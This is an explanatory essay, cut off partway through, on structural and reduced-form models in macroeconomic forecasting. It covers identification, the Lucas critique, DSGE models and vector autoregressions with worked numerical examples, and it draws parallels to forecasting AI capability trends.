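# Structural and reduced-form models in macroeconomic forecasting, and what their record teaches about forecasting AI

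## What structural and reduced-form models are

Macroeconomic forecasting predicts economy-wide quantities, such as national income, inflation and unemployment. Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about which kind of model to use. A structural model is a set of equations, each intended to describe a separate mechanism or decision, such as how much households spend, that could change while the others stay the same. A reduced-form model relates observable quantities directly to one another without describing the mechanisms. People who forecast AI progress face a choice that looks similar. They can project the computing power that goes into AI systems and use that to predict what the systems will be able to do, or they can extend the trend in what the systems can do.

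People often summarize the economists' dispute by saying that reduced-form models forecast better and that policy analysis needs structural ones. These are empirical claims that don't follow from the definitions of the models.

### A two-equation economy

The smallest useful example has two equations:

C = a + bY + u

Y = C + I

Here C is household consumption, Y is national income and I is investment. The first equation describes a decision. Households spend a fixed amount a whatever happens, plus a share b of each dollar of income, and u is a random shock, zero on average, that stands for everything else that moves their spending. The second equation is bookkeeping: in an economy without a government or foreign trade, income equals consumption plus investment. Income depends on consumption and consumption depends on income, so neither equation gives a forecast by itself. Putting the first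 into the second gives Y = a + bY + u + I, and collecting the terms in Y gives

Y = (a + I + u) / (1 − b)

Suppose a is 100 (in billions of dollars) and b is 0.6. The solved equation is then Y = 250 + 2.5 × I, plus the effect of the shock. An extra dollar of investment adds 2.50 dollars to income, because whoever earns that dollar spends 60 cents of it, which becomes someone else's income, and so on. Without a shock, income is 750 when investment is 200, and rises to 800 when investment rises to 220.

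A forecaster who has never heard of a or b, and has no theory of household spending, can reach the same forecast by plotting past income against past investment and drawing the best straight line through the points. Given enough years of data, she will find the same line, 250 + 2.5 × I, which gives 800 for an investment of 220.

Then households turn cautious, and b falls to 0.5. The line is now 200 + 2 × I, so an investment of 220 produces an income of only 640. She forecasts 800 and misses by 160. An economist who knew the consumption equation and had learned the new value of b would have forecast 640, but one who had the right equations and still believed that b was 0.6 would also have forecast 800.

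Christ worked at the Cowles Commission, the research group that developed much of this vocabulary. In *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* (1951), he argued that the solved equations are enough for prediction so long as the structure stays the same from the years that supplied the data to the year of the forecast. If the structure changes, the forecaster also needs the old structural parameters and some knowledge of how the change affects them. Christ expected this to matter a good deal in practice, because a new policy often changes the structure.

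Economists call Y and C endogenous variables, because the equations jointly determine them. Investment is exogenous in this example, meaning that it comes from outside the system and, in Christ's stricter definition, is statistically independent of the shocks. The solved equation is the reduced form. It has an endogenous variable alone on the left and only shocks and variables fixed beforehand on the right. Economists now use "reduced form" more loosely, for almost any forecast that someone has fitted to data without first writing down a structural model of the mechanism. One example is the vector autoregression, which predicts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them.

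### Identification

The forecaster could recover b from the slope of her line, because 2.5 equals 1/(1 − b), which makes b 0.6. But this works only because investment varied for reasons unrelated to income or consumption. Suppose instead that investment had stayed at 200 every year and only the mood of households had varied. If households wanted to spend 20 more at every level of income, income would rise by 50, from 750 to 800, and consumption would also rise by 50, from 550 to 600. A plot of consumption against income would be a straight line with a slope of 1, which could be misread as showing that households spend every extra dollar they get. More years of the same data would not help her recover the true value of 0.6.

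This is a failure of identification. A structural parameter is identified if someone with unlimited data could work out its value, so the problem is different from having too few observations. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, explained it with a market for a single good, where an economist sees only the prices and quantities at which supply meets demand. He imagined a prankster, "taking delight in fraud", who knows the true supply and demand equations, blends them in two different proportions, and presents one blend as the demand equation and the other as the supply equation.

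Suppose, for example, that true demand is q = 100 − 2p and true supply is q = 10 + p, apart from shocks, so the market settles at a price of 30 and a quantity of 40. Averaging two parts of the demand equation with one part of the supply equation gives a false demand curve, q = 70 − p. Averaging one part of demand with five parts of supply gives a false supply curve, q = 25 + 0.5p. The false demand curve still slopes down and the false supply curve still slopes up, as theory requires, and they cross at the same price and quantity. Blending the shocks in the same proportions makes the false pair hold for every observation that satisfies the true pair. But if the government charges sellers a tax of 9 per unit, the true equations imply that sales fall from 40 to 34, while the false ones imply that they fall only to 37. Christ argued that identification matters because structures that account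 equally well for the same observations generally differ in what they imply about economic policy.

The solution Koopmans described requires information beyond the price and quantity data. Suppose the good is a crop, and that rainfall affects supply but has no direct effect on demand. Wet and dry years then shift the supply curve but not the demand curve, so the resulting prices and quantities trace out demand. The prankster can no longer forge a demand equation, because any blend of the two equations would include rainfall, which doesn't belong in the demand equation. He can still forge the supply equation. To determine that one, the economist needs a variable that shifts demand but not supply, such as consumers' income. If rainfall turns out not to affect the harvest, the demand equation can't be determined either.

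Investment played the same role in the two-equation economy as rainfall did in the other example. In both cases, the economist has to assume that a variable stays out of a particular equation, because the data alone do not establish this. Koopmans concluded that one can deduce the statistical regularities from the structure, but cannot deduce the structure from the regularities without a theory of which variables enter which equation.

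### Three questions

Even a well-identified parameter may be of no use for policy if it changes when the policy does. Suppose the government in the two-equation economy introduces a tax of one sixth of income and saves the revenue. If households still spend 0.6 of each dollar they receive after tax, they spend 0.5 of each dollar they earn before tax, and with investment at 220, income is 640. The fitted line gives 800, because no year in the record had such a tax. The structural forecast does better, but only if b stays at 0.6 after the tax is introduced. Economists call a parameter policy-invariant if it keeps its value when the policy rule changes.

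Whether b has that property is a question of fact. Households that expected the tax to be brief might draw on their savings and spend as much as before. In that case b, as a share of after-tax income, would rise to 0.72, national income would stay at 800, and the crude line would forecast better than the structural model. The Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when they expect different policy, concerns shifts like this, and it can still apply to a model that has a consumption equation.

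Arguments about models often confuse three questions that are separate in the example. One is what will happen if things go on as they are, and the fitted line may be enough to answer it. Another is what would happen if a policy or an input were different, which calls for a counterfactual forecast. The line can sometimes provide that too. If the government wants to know the effect of 20 more of investment, and investment has often varied by that much for unrelated reasons, the answer is 50, and there is no need to know b. The effect of the tax is harder to forecast because the tax changes one of the equations.

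Economists also use models to explain why something happened. Suppose investment was 220 and income was 850, when the line predicted 800. The line can't explain the extra 50. With the consumption equation, an economist can trace it to households that spent 20 more than their income would account for, and to the further rounds of spending that followed. This is a kind of explanation, but it doesn't improve next year's forecast if such shocks arrive at random. Good forecasts under an unchanged policy are therefore only weak evidence of a model's worth for the other two purposes, and the same is true of inferring that a model will forecast well because it explained last year convincingly.

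### Scoring a forecast

Whether an average error of two percentage points is good depends on how hard the series was to predict. Economists therefore compare a model's forecasts with a naive benchmark, which is a forecast that uses no theory, such as the last observed value (a random walk forecast) or the long-run average. A model that is less accurate than such a benchmark has not improved the forecast, even if its equations are sensible.

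The usual score for a set of forecasts is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss. A lower score is better. If a model misses by 1, 1 and 5 points in three years, the squares are 1, 1 and 25, which average 9, so the RMSE is 3. A no-change forecast that missed by 3 points every year would tie with the model, even though the model came closer in two of the three years. Because squaring gives large misses much more weight, one recession can determine the result of a comparison that covers many quiet years.

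The data available to the forecaster also matter. A model can fit the past closely because its builder adjusted it until it did. Christ observed that economists tend to choose a model's form after looking at the data, which makes its stated margins of error too small. His own test partly addressed this problem by checking predictions against 1948, a year he had kept out of the estimation. The model was his revision of the economist Lawrence Klein's model of the United States, re-estimated with 1946 and 1947 added to Klein's data.

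That was still a test after the fact, since 1948 was over when he ran it. A real-time forecast uses only the data available at its date, whether a forecaster made it then or a researcher reconstructed it later. Real-time forecasts are usually less accurate, because statistical agencies revise their first figures, sometimes by a lot, and the forecaster has to predict the exogenous variables as well. In the two-equation economy, someone who expected investment of 210 when it turned out to be 220 would forecast an income of 775 and miss by 25, even with an equation that was exactly right.

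### The same choice in AI

AI has no national accounts, so a forecaster must first choose a measure of capability. The research group METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers mostly pay human experts to do software tasks against the clock, fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the AI itself usually finishes them several times faster than a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and said that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. In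 November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that bear on AI research itself were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is broader. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks, which here means standard tests, not naive forecasts. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty together, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

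Direct extrapolation extends the trend in a capability measure over calendar time without modeling its causes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls starting a forecast this way. The longest measured horizon was about five hours and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so extending that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A compute-based forecast instead projects training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and then converts it into capability. Because developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same capability with fewer operations, some forecasts use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. If algorithms are three times as efficient as in some base year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁶.

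These terms come from economics and may not fit AI forecasting well. A compute-based forecast resembles a structural model in that its parts can change separately. For example, a chip shortage could slow the growth of compute without changing the efficiency of algorithms. But the step from compute to capability may itself be a curve fitted to past models, which would make it reduced-form, like the line 250 + 2.5 × I. Identification is also a concern, because nobody directly observes the factor for better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, uses its capability estimates both to forecast capability and to estimate how fast algorithms improve. AI capability is also less well defined than national income. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take a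 person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so a trend in time horizons could bend at such a point even if the underlying progress continued at the same pace.

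## The case for structural models

Economists who favour structural models argue that a statistical regularity lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and that someone who knows only the regularity can't tell which changes would end it. The Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo were the first to state this argument precisely.

### Autonomous relations

Frisch wrote about "autonomous" relations in a 1938 memorandum for a Cambridge conference on Jan Tinbergen's statistical work for the League of Nations. Haavelmo took over the term and in 1944 explained it using the example of a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can record how far she presses the gas pedal and how fast the car goes, and fit an accurate curve to the two. The curve is all she needs to hold a given speed. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it has very little autonomy because it may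 fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a high degree of autonomy because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the others.

Haavelmo defined the degree of autonomy by imagining all the structures an economy might plausibly have. The more of them a relation would hold in, the more autonomous it is. A relation derived by combining several others is never more autonomous than they are, and is usually less so, because it depends on all of them holding at once. The line 250 + 2.5 × I, for example, failed under the income tax even though the consumption equation still held.

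A relation can hold for decades without being autonomous, because nothing has happened to upset it. Its record shows only that it survived the changes that occurred. Haavelmo similarly argued that a factor with a large potential influence may contribute nothing to the data because it has hardly moved. An economist who tests that factor will find no effect and drop it from the equation, and will then be unable to explain what happens when it does move.

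He admitted that neither logic nor statistics can show which relations are autonomous. Finding them takes factual knowledge and intuition, and he called it an art. So an economist who calls an equation structural is making a judgement about the world that may be wrong.

The Cowles Commission turned these ideas into a research programme. In 1947 Koopmans, one of its economists, published *Measurement Without Theory*, an attack on a book by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell that described business cycles in great statistical detail. He objected that they treated economic movements like "the eruptions of a mysterious volcano whose boiling caldron can never be penetrated" (reprinted on the blog Uneasy Money). Economists know something about why people buy, sell and invest, and he thought it perverse to leave that knowledge out. Without theory, he argued, the figures could not support conclusions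 about policy.

### Marschak's firm

Jacob Marschak, who directed the commission from 1943 to 1948, asked the more practical question of how much of the structure a given decision requires. *Slutsky meets Marschak* (Weyl, 2009) summarizes his advice as to begin applied research by finding the smallest set of assumptions and data that the prediction needs. His 1953 example was a firm facing a tax. A version with invented numbers shows how the advice works.

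Suppose a monopolist can sell q units at a price of 20 − q dollars, each unit costs 4 dollars to make, and the government charges a tax of 2 dollars a unit. Profit is then (14 − q) × q. As long as demand, costs and the tax stay the same, the firm can find its most profitable output from the past correlation between output and profit, without knowing any of this. If it has tried outputs of 5, 6 and 8 over the years and earned 45, 48 and 48 dollars, it can draw a smooth curve through those points and see that profit peaks at an output of 7.

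Now the government announces that the tax will rise to 6 dollars. Profit becomes (10 − q) × q, which peaks at an output of 5, where the firm earns 25. If the firm trusts its old curve and keeps making 7, it earns 21. The only structural knowledge it needs to do better is that it will pay 4 dollars more per unit. It can then subtract 4q from the old curve to get the new one, so it still doesn't need to know its demand and costs separately.

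The government wants to know how much revenue the higher tax will raise. If officials assume that output will stay at 7, they will expect 42 dollars and collect 30. If the tax has changed many times before, they can plot output against the tax rate, see that output falls by half a unit for each extra dollar, and correctly forecast 30 without a theory of the firm. If the tax has never changed, they need the demand and cost equations, and they have to assume that the firm maximizes profit. Even a long record of tax changes won't help them with a new kind of policy, such as a price ceiling of 11 dollars. They would need the demand equation to work out that buyers want 9 units at that price, which is how many the firm would sell.

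The example supports a narrower claim than "policy analysis needs a structural model". Haile (2021) explains in *Structural vs. Reduced Form* that a reduced form is enough to answer a counterfactual question if the change leaves intact the mapping from outside variables and shocks to outcomes. The case for structural models is strongest for policies that nobody has tried. According to Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, forecasting the effects of such policies requires a structural model that also has new ingredients.

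### The large Keynesian models

The Klein model that Christ revised had sixteen equations. Its successors in the 1950s and 1960s were much larger, and the largest eventually had hundreds or thousands. They followed the outline of Keynes's theory, in which spending drives output. Economists wrote separate equations for variables such as consumption, investment, wages and prices, estimated the coefficients mostly from data since the Second World War, and solved the whole system by computer. To compare two policies, they solved the model once with each policy's path for taxes or government spending.

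These models were meant to be structural, but theory played a fairly small part in them. It suggested which variables belonged in an equation, and modelers often relied on the data to determine the rest. They mostly used past values to represent expectations. A consumption equation, for instance, might include last year's income as a stand-in for what households expected to earn.

Heckman writes in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999) that by the mid-1960s economists widely saw the Cowles programme as "an intellectual success but an empirical failure". But the critic who did most to discredit the Keynesian models as guides to policy judged their forecasts more favourably.

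### The Lucas critique

That critic was Robert Lucas. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that simulations with the large models could in principle give no useful information about the effects of alternative policies, however well the models forecast the next few quarters. He wrote the standard framework as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is everything that comes from outside it, including policy, ε is a random shock, and θ is the list of parameters economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. To evaluate a policy, economists changed the path of x and held F and θ fixed.

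Lucas's argument against this has two premises. The first is that the equations in F describe decisions, which people make as well as they can given their circumstances. The second is that the best decision depends on how the variables that matter to the decision maker, such as prices, taxes and income, will behave. How much to save or whether to buy a machine depends on conditions next year as well as this year. A new policy rule changes how those variables behave, so it changes the best decisions and therefore θ. In Lucas's notation θ becomes θ(λ), where λ is the policy rule, and an economist who wants to evaluate a new rule has to know how θ varies with λ.

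The logic is hard to fault, but it does not show how far θ moves, and a small enough shift would do no harm in practice. It also assumes that people's expectations follow the actual policy. Lucas recognized that if a government changes course without announcing any pattern, people learn of it slowly and respond unpredictably. He concluded that no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies, and that economists can evaluate only rules that the public understands. This limit applies to structural models as much as to the ones he criticized.

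Lucas argued that the Keynesian models forecast well because forecasters did not use them as the textbooks described. They re-estimated the equations often, mostly ignored data from before 1947, and when an equation had missed in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted its constant term to compensate. In effect they treated θ as something that drifts. Suppose the share that households spend moves by a random step of about 0.02 each quarter. An estimate of 0.6 is then a good guide to the next quarter. But random steps accumulate with the square root of their number, so after 100 quarters the typical drift is 0.2 and the estimate is nearly useless. A model can therefore have small errors at short range and still be almost no help in predicting the long-run effects of a policy.

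Lucas wrote that the major contributors to econometric theory, Marschak in particular, had anticipated most of his criticisms. His contribution was to work through the main equations of the models then in use and show where expectations entered each one.

### One household, two income processes

Consumption was his easiest case. Suppose a household can borrow and save at an interest rate r and prefers to spend the same amount every year. After a surprise, its income gradually returns to normal. If income is a dollar above normal this year, the household expects it to be ρ dollars above normal next year, ρ² dollars the year after, and so on, where ρ is the persistence of income.

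Let r be 0.05 and ρ be 0.9, and suppose that the household earns 1,000 dollars more than it expected. It then also expects an extra 900 dollars next year, 810 the year after that, and so on. Discounted at 5%, the whole stream is worth 7,000 dollars today. To spend one more dollar every year forever, starting now, costs 21 dollars today, so the household can afford to raise its spending by 7,000/21, or 333 dollars a year. If ρ is 0, the surprise is a single windfall worth 1,000 dollars, and the household raises its spending by 1,000/21, or 48 dollars. In general, spending rises by

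r / (1 + r − ρ)

for each dollar of surprise income, which is 0.33 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.05 when it is 0.

An economist with years of data from the economy in which ρ is 0.9 could regress changes in consumption on surprises in income and get a coefficient of 0.33. The regression would fit the data and continue to forecast well. Suppose the government then sends every household 1,000 dollars and explains that the payment won't be repeated. The regression predicts that each household will spend an extra 333 dollars, but each spends only 48. The 0.33 reflected both households' preferences and the persistence of their income, and although their preferences are the same, this extra income doesn't last. Lucas gave a similar warning about temporary tax surcharges, the case in which b rose to 0.72 in the two-equation economy, and added that they would disrupt the models' short-term forecasts as well.

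The structural forecast is only as good as its theory of the household, but someone who knows the theory can also check it before the policy changes. The theory requires the coefficient in the consumption equation to equal r/(1 + r − ρ), and the income data supply a separate estimate of ρ. If that estimate is 0.9 but households spend 0.6 of each income surprise, something in the theory is wrong. Perhaps many households can't borrow, in which case they would also spend much more than 48 dollars of a one-time payment.

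Lucas tried to show that the errors could be large, using the example of a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machines. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies by assuming that firms expected every tax change to last. With an interest rate of 14% and wear of 15% a year, a machine priced at 1,000 dollars costs a firm 290 dollars to hold for a year without the credit, made up of 140 in interest and 150 in wear. A permanent credit of 10% lowers both the purchase price and the later resale value by a tenth, so the yearly cost falls by 29 dollars, to 261.

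Now suppose the credit comes and goes, absent for five years on average and then available for one. A firm that buys in a credit year pays 900 dollars for a machine that will be worth its full price, less wear, the next year, so its yearly cost is 176 dollars. In an ordinary year the cost is 307 dollars, slightly more than with no credit at all, because next year's machines may be cheaper. Buying in a credit year saves 131 dollars compared with an ordinary year, about four and a half times the 29 dollars that a permanent credit saves. Firms would therefore crowd their purchases into credit years. Lucas noted that the ratio depends on his assumption that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce it somewhat.

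The third case had prompted the paper. The large models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's alternative, a seller sees the price of her own product rise and can't tell whether demand for it has gone up or all prices are rising. She guesses that it's some of each and produces a little more. Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, and output rises 1% above its trend for each point of inflation above 2%. The data will then seem to show a stable trade-off. A government that tries to exploit this trade-off by holding inflation at 4% gets 2% more output at first. Once sellers expect 4%, output returns to trend, but inflation stays at 4%.

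### How a DSGE model is built

Some economists tried to repair the existing models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, described a way to simulate policies with them while letting expectations adjust to each policy. A more ambitious approach was to build new models, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, that start from people's decisions. Their coefficients could change with policy while preferences and technology stayed the same. The best-known example is the model of the United States by Smets and Wouters (2007), in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*. Whelan (2016), in *The Smets-Wouters Model*, notes that the European Central Bank and other central banks have used models like it for policy analysis.

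The modeller begins with the aims and limits of the people in the economy. In Smets and Wouters's model, households choose how much to consume, work and invest to maximize their satisfaction over an endless future, and they judge their consumption partly by what people consumed in the previous quarter. Firms hire labour, rent capital and set prices. Each quarter, only a randomly chosen fraction of firms can pick a new price, and the others raise theirs in line with inflation. Wages work the same way. The central bank follows a rule instead of optimizing, and raises the interest rate when inflation or output is high.

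The next step is to write down the first-order conditions, which are the equations that hold when no small change of plan would leave anyone better off. Take a simpler household, for which the value of one more dollar of consumption is 1/C. If it saves the dollar instead, it gets 1 + r dollars next quarter, whose value it discounts by a factor β because it is impatient. At the best plan the two uses are worth the same:

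1/C(t) = β(1 + r) × the expected value of 1/C(t+1)

Economists call this the consumption Euler equation. If β(1 + r) is 1, the household plans to keep its consumption constant. If the interest rate rises until the product is 1.01, the household plans for its consumption to grow by about 1%, which means consuming less now.

A system of such equations is hard to solve exactly, so modellers linearise it. They replace each curve with a straight line that is accurate near the economy's long-run growth path, and measure every variable as a deviation from that path. The household's condition becomes

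c(t) = expected c(t+1) − (i(t) − expected inflation)

where i is the interest rate. In Smets and Wouters's version, current consumption also depends on past consumption and on hours worked. The weights come from the preferences. With their average estimates, last quarter's consumption gets a weight of about 0.41 and next quarter's expected consumption about 0.59, and a rise of one point in the quarterly real interest rate lowers consumption by about 0.12% if expectations don't change.

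The equations still contain expectations, which nobody observes. Modellers remove them by assuming that people forecast as well as the model allows. Suppose that inflation equals 0.9 times expected inflation plus a cost pressure z, and that half of any cost pressure remains a quarter later. If inflation is some multiple k of z, people expect inflation of 0.5kz next quarter, so k must equal 0.45k + 1, which makes it about 1.8. If cost pressures vanished after one quarter, k would be 1. A statistician would therefore find a different relation between inflation and cost pressure in the two cases, even though the pricing equation is the same.

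A DSGE model addresses the Lucas critique by letting expectations change with policy. To evaluate a new policy rule, the economist substitutes it for the old one, keeps preferences and technology fixed, and solves for expectations again, which changes the coefficients that describe the data. The solved model is a reduced form, in which each variable depends on the previous state of the economy and on new shocks. Theory ties its coefficients together, so there are fewer parameters to estimate. Smets and Wouters estimated 36, while a vector autoregression with seven variables and four past quarters of each has 203 coefficients.

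The data are seven quarterly US series from 1966 to 2004: growth in output, consumption, investment and real wages; hours worked; inflation; and the interest rate that the Federal Reserve controls. The model has seven kinds of shock, which affect productivity, the efficiency of investment, the premium that savers require for risk, government and foreign spending, monetary policy, the margin that firms add to prices, and the margin that workers add to wages. With fewer shocks than series, the model would imply exact relations among the series that real data never satisfy.

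Smets and Wouters used Bayesian estimation, starting with a prior for each parameter, which is a range of plausible values with the more likely ones weighted more heavily. Each set of parameter values implies a forecast distribution for every quarter in the sample, and sets whose forecasts were closer to what happened gain weight. They initially put the chance that a firm must keep its old pricing plan for another quarter at about 0.5. The data raised that estimate to 0.66, which means that firms reconsider their prices about every three quarters.

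The data did not inform every parameter so well. The estimate of how readily people work more when wages rise hardly differed from the prior. Smets and Wouters fixed five other parameters in advance, and said three of them were clearly not identified. Putting an optimizing household in the equations doesn't remove the problem Koopmans described with his prankster, so some of the numbers still come from the modeller.

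### What a structural model is supposed to provide

The main argument for structural models is that they can forecast under policies that have never been tried. Smets and Wouters estimated that the Federal Reserve eventually raised its interest rate by about two points for each point of inflation. An economist can change that number to one and a half and solve the model again to estimate what would have happened, even if the data include no period with that response. But the answer depends on the model's other parameters staying the same, including the fraction of firms that can choose a new price each quarter, and firms might well reconsider their prices more often if inflation were higher. Heckman, himself a structural econometrician, wrote in 1999 that economists had yet to carry out the programme of estimating parameters that stay the same when policy changes.

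Supporters also value the explanation that comes with each forecast. Because the model has as many shocks as data series, an economist can attribute every past movement in the data to particular shocks and identify which ones drive the forecast for next year. Smets and Wouters found that shocks to spending and investment explained much of the short-term movement in output, while shocks to wage margins and productivity explained most of the longer-term movement. They attributed the calmer economy after 1984 mostly to smaller shocks.

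Such accounts depend on the labels given to the shocks. Smets and Wouters acknowledged that the shock they called a rise in wage margins could equally be a fall in people's willingness to work. The difference matters to a central bank. If workers use their bargaining power to push up wages, output falls below what the economy could produce. If they want more leisure, the economy's potential falls too, leaving the bank a smaller gap to close.

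The last argument for structural models is that they keep long-run forecasts consistent. A purely statistical model fitted to a few decades of data may project consumption to outgrow income indefinitely. In Smets and Wouters's model, output, consumption, investment and real wages share one trend, estimated at 0.43% a quarter, so long-run forecasts of the four can't keep diverging. They reported that the restrictions also improved the model's forecasts compared with those of an ordinary vector autoregression. Inflation can't permanently raise output in the model either, because firms that can't choose a new price still raise their old one in line with inflation. Smets and Wouters assumed this, so their estimates can't settle the dispute over inflation and unemployment that prompted Lucas's critique.

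## The case for reduced-form models

Every structural model needs assumptions like that one because, as Koopmans showed, data alone can't determine which variables belong in which equation. Economists who prefer reduced forms doubt that anyone knows enough to make such assumptions for a whole economy, and they say a forecaster can usually do without them.

### Incredible restrictions

The large Keynesian models relied on leaving many variables out of their equations, as rainfall is left out of the demand for a crop. Liu (1960), in *Underidentification, Structural Estimation, and Forecasting*, argued that most of these omissions were wrong because economic theory calls for many more variables in each equation than the modellers had included. Once those variables are added, too few are left out of each equation to tell the equations apart. Liu thought that if the published estimates looked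 reasonable, it was probably because the errors from omitting different variables had cancelled out. He concluded that the best forecasts were likely to come from reduced forms fitted directly by least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors.

The models kept growing anyway. In his Nobel lecture, *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, Sims (2012) recalled that a 1965 volume presented a model with about 150 estimated equations when about 44 quarters of data existed. With so few observations, modelers could not estimate even one equation without leaving out most of the model's variables. They therefore omitted variables as much because they lacked data as because of economic theory.

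The fullest attack on this practice is Sims's *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), which calls the identification of the large models "incredible". One of its arguments is against writing equations one at a time. A household makes its decisions about spending, work and saving jointly, so if the interest rate affects its saving, the rate in principle belongs in the equations for spending and work as well. Leaving it out of the labour equation may do little harm if the modeller only wants that equation. But a model built from dozens of such equations combines omissions that nobody has examined together, and the combination may be quite unreasonable.

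Identification also depended on exogenous variables, which are determined outside the system. One version of the Federal Reserve-MIT model treated more than 90 variables as exogenous. Sims thought that many were treated this way by default, because explaining variables such as exports or farm prices would have taken too much work. Federal spending was treated as exogenous because the government controls it, although the government plainly responds to the economy. To identify their equations, modellers also made assumptions about how many quarters an influence lasts, although they did not know this.

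Expectations make identification harder, because they give people a reason to respond to variables that would otherwise be safe to leave out of an equation. The weather in Brazil has no effect on how much Americans like coffee, but Americans who read about a frost there may stock up before the price rises. Lucas and others responded by letting the frost affect demand only through the price that a well-informed buyer would expect. Sims accepted that this can restore identification in some cases, but he saw a deeper problem with it.

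In a simplified version of Sims's argument, a firm hires in advance based on the demand it expects next quarter, with weight b₁, and the quarter after, with weight b₂. Suppose half of any rise in demand persists from one quarter to the next. After a rise of 1, the firm expects 0.5 and then 0.25, so its hiring rises by 0.5b₁ + 0.25b₂. If the data show that hiring rises by 0.4, the weights could be 0.8 and 0, or 0.4 and 0.8, and more data from the same economy won't show which pair is right. Now suppose a new policy makes 0.9 of any rise persist. The first pair implies that hiring will rise by 0.72, and the second that it will rise by 1.01. So the data don't determine the weights an economist would need to answer Lucas's question. Theory sometimes ties the weights together, but in Sims's view it often doesn't restrict the parameters economists want to estimate.

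A model can still forecast despite these problems. The prankster's false curves would have forecast an undisturbed market as well as the true ones. Sims considered the large models useful for forecasting, and for much policy work, despite the way they were identified. He asked whether economists could get the same use from a model without pretending to have identified it.

### Vector autoregressions

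His proposal was the vector autoregression, or VAR. With two variables, growth g and inflation π, and one past year of each, it consists of two equations:

g(t) = 1.4 + 0.5g(t−1) − 0.2π(t−1) + e₁(t)

π(t) = 0.2 + 0.1g(t−1) + 0.8π(t−1) + e₂(t)

The numbers are invented, and a forecaster would estimate them by least squares, one equation at a time. The e terms are the parts of growth and inflation that the past doesn't predict. If growth is 3% and inflation 4% this year, the forecast for next year is 2.1% growth and 3.7% inflation. Putting those forecasts back into the equations gives 1.7% and 3.4% for the year after, and repeating this long enough brings both forecasts to 2%.

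Every variable appears in every equation, so the forecaster only has to choose the variables and the number of past periods. But the coefficients have no clear meaning. The −0.2 might arise because inflation discourages spending or because the central bank usually raises interest rates after inflation goes up, though the forecast is the same either way.

Sims estimated VARs for the United States and West Germany, each with six variables (money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices) and four past quarters of each. He used them to test assumptions in other economists' models. Economists commonly estimated equations for wages and prices while taking the rest of the economy as given, for example, and he decisively rejected this assumption for both countries. But his own equations shifted significantly when he split the data at 1958 or 1971, in the American case mainly in the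 equation for import prices. The American projections were also reasonable for only about ten years, after which wages, prices and money drifted out of step in a way he called nonsensical. Supporters of structural models complain about this long-run failing.

### Too many coefficients

A VAR needs a lot of data because it has many coefficients to estimate. With seven series and four past quarters, each equation has 29 coefficients (7 × 4 = 28 on past values, plus a constant), for a total of 203. With 14 series, the total would be 798. The number of coefficients rises roughly with the square of the number of series, while the number of quarters on record stays the same.

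Least squares fits some of the noise in the data, and it fits more when the equation has more coefficients. If a forecaster fits an equation with k coefficients to T quarters of data, and the unpredictable shock has a variance of 1, the average squared error is about 1 − k/T in those quarters and about 1 + k/(T − k) in new ones. With 29 coefficients and 60 quarters, the typical error is about 0.7 points in the fitted quarters and 1.4 in new ones, even if the equation includes exactly the right variables.

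Suppose a second forecaster uses only a constant and last quarter's value of the series. She leaves out real influences that add half as much variance as the shock itself. Her equation is false, but it has 2 coefficients instead of 29, and its typical error of about 1.25 points is smaller than the correct equation's. This advantage depends on how much data there is. With 156 quarters, the number in Smets and Wouters's sample, the correct equation misses by about 1.1 points and hers misses by 1.23.

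Edge and Gürkaynak write in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* that a seven-variable VAR with four lags usually overfits, and that adding prior beliefs corrects this. Robert Litterman, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Sims, then at the University of Minnesota, had developed a standard set of these beliefs, known as the Minnesota prior. Doan, Litterman and Sims (1983), *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, applies a version of it to a model that forecasts ten series from the past six months of each, which has 600 coefficients plus the constants.

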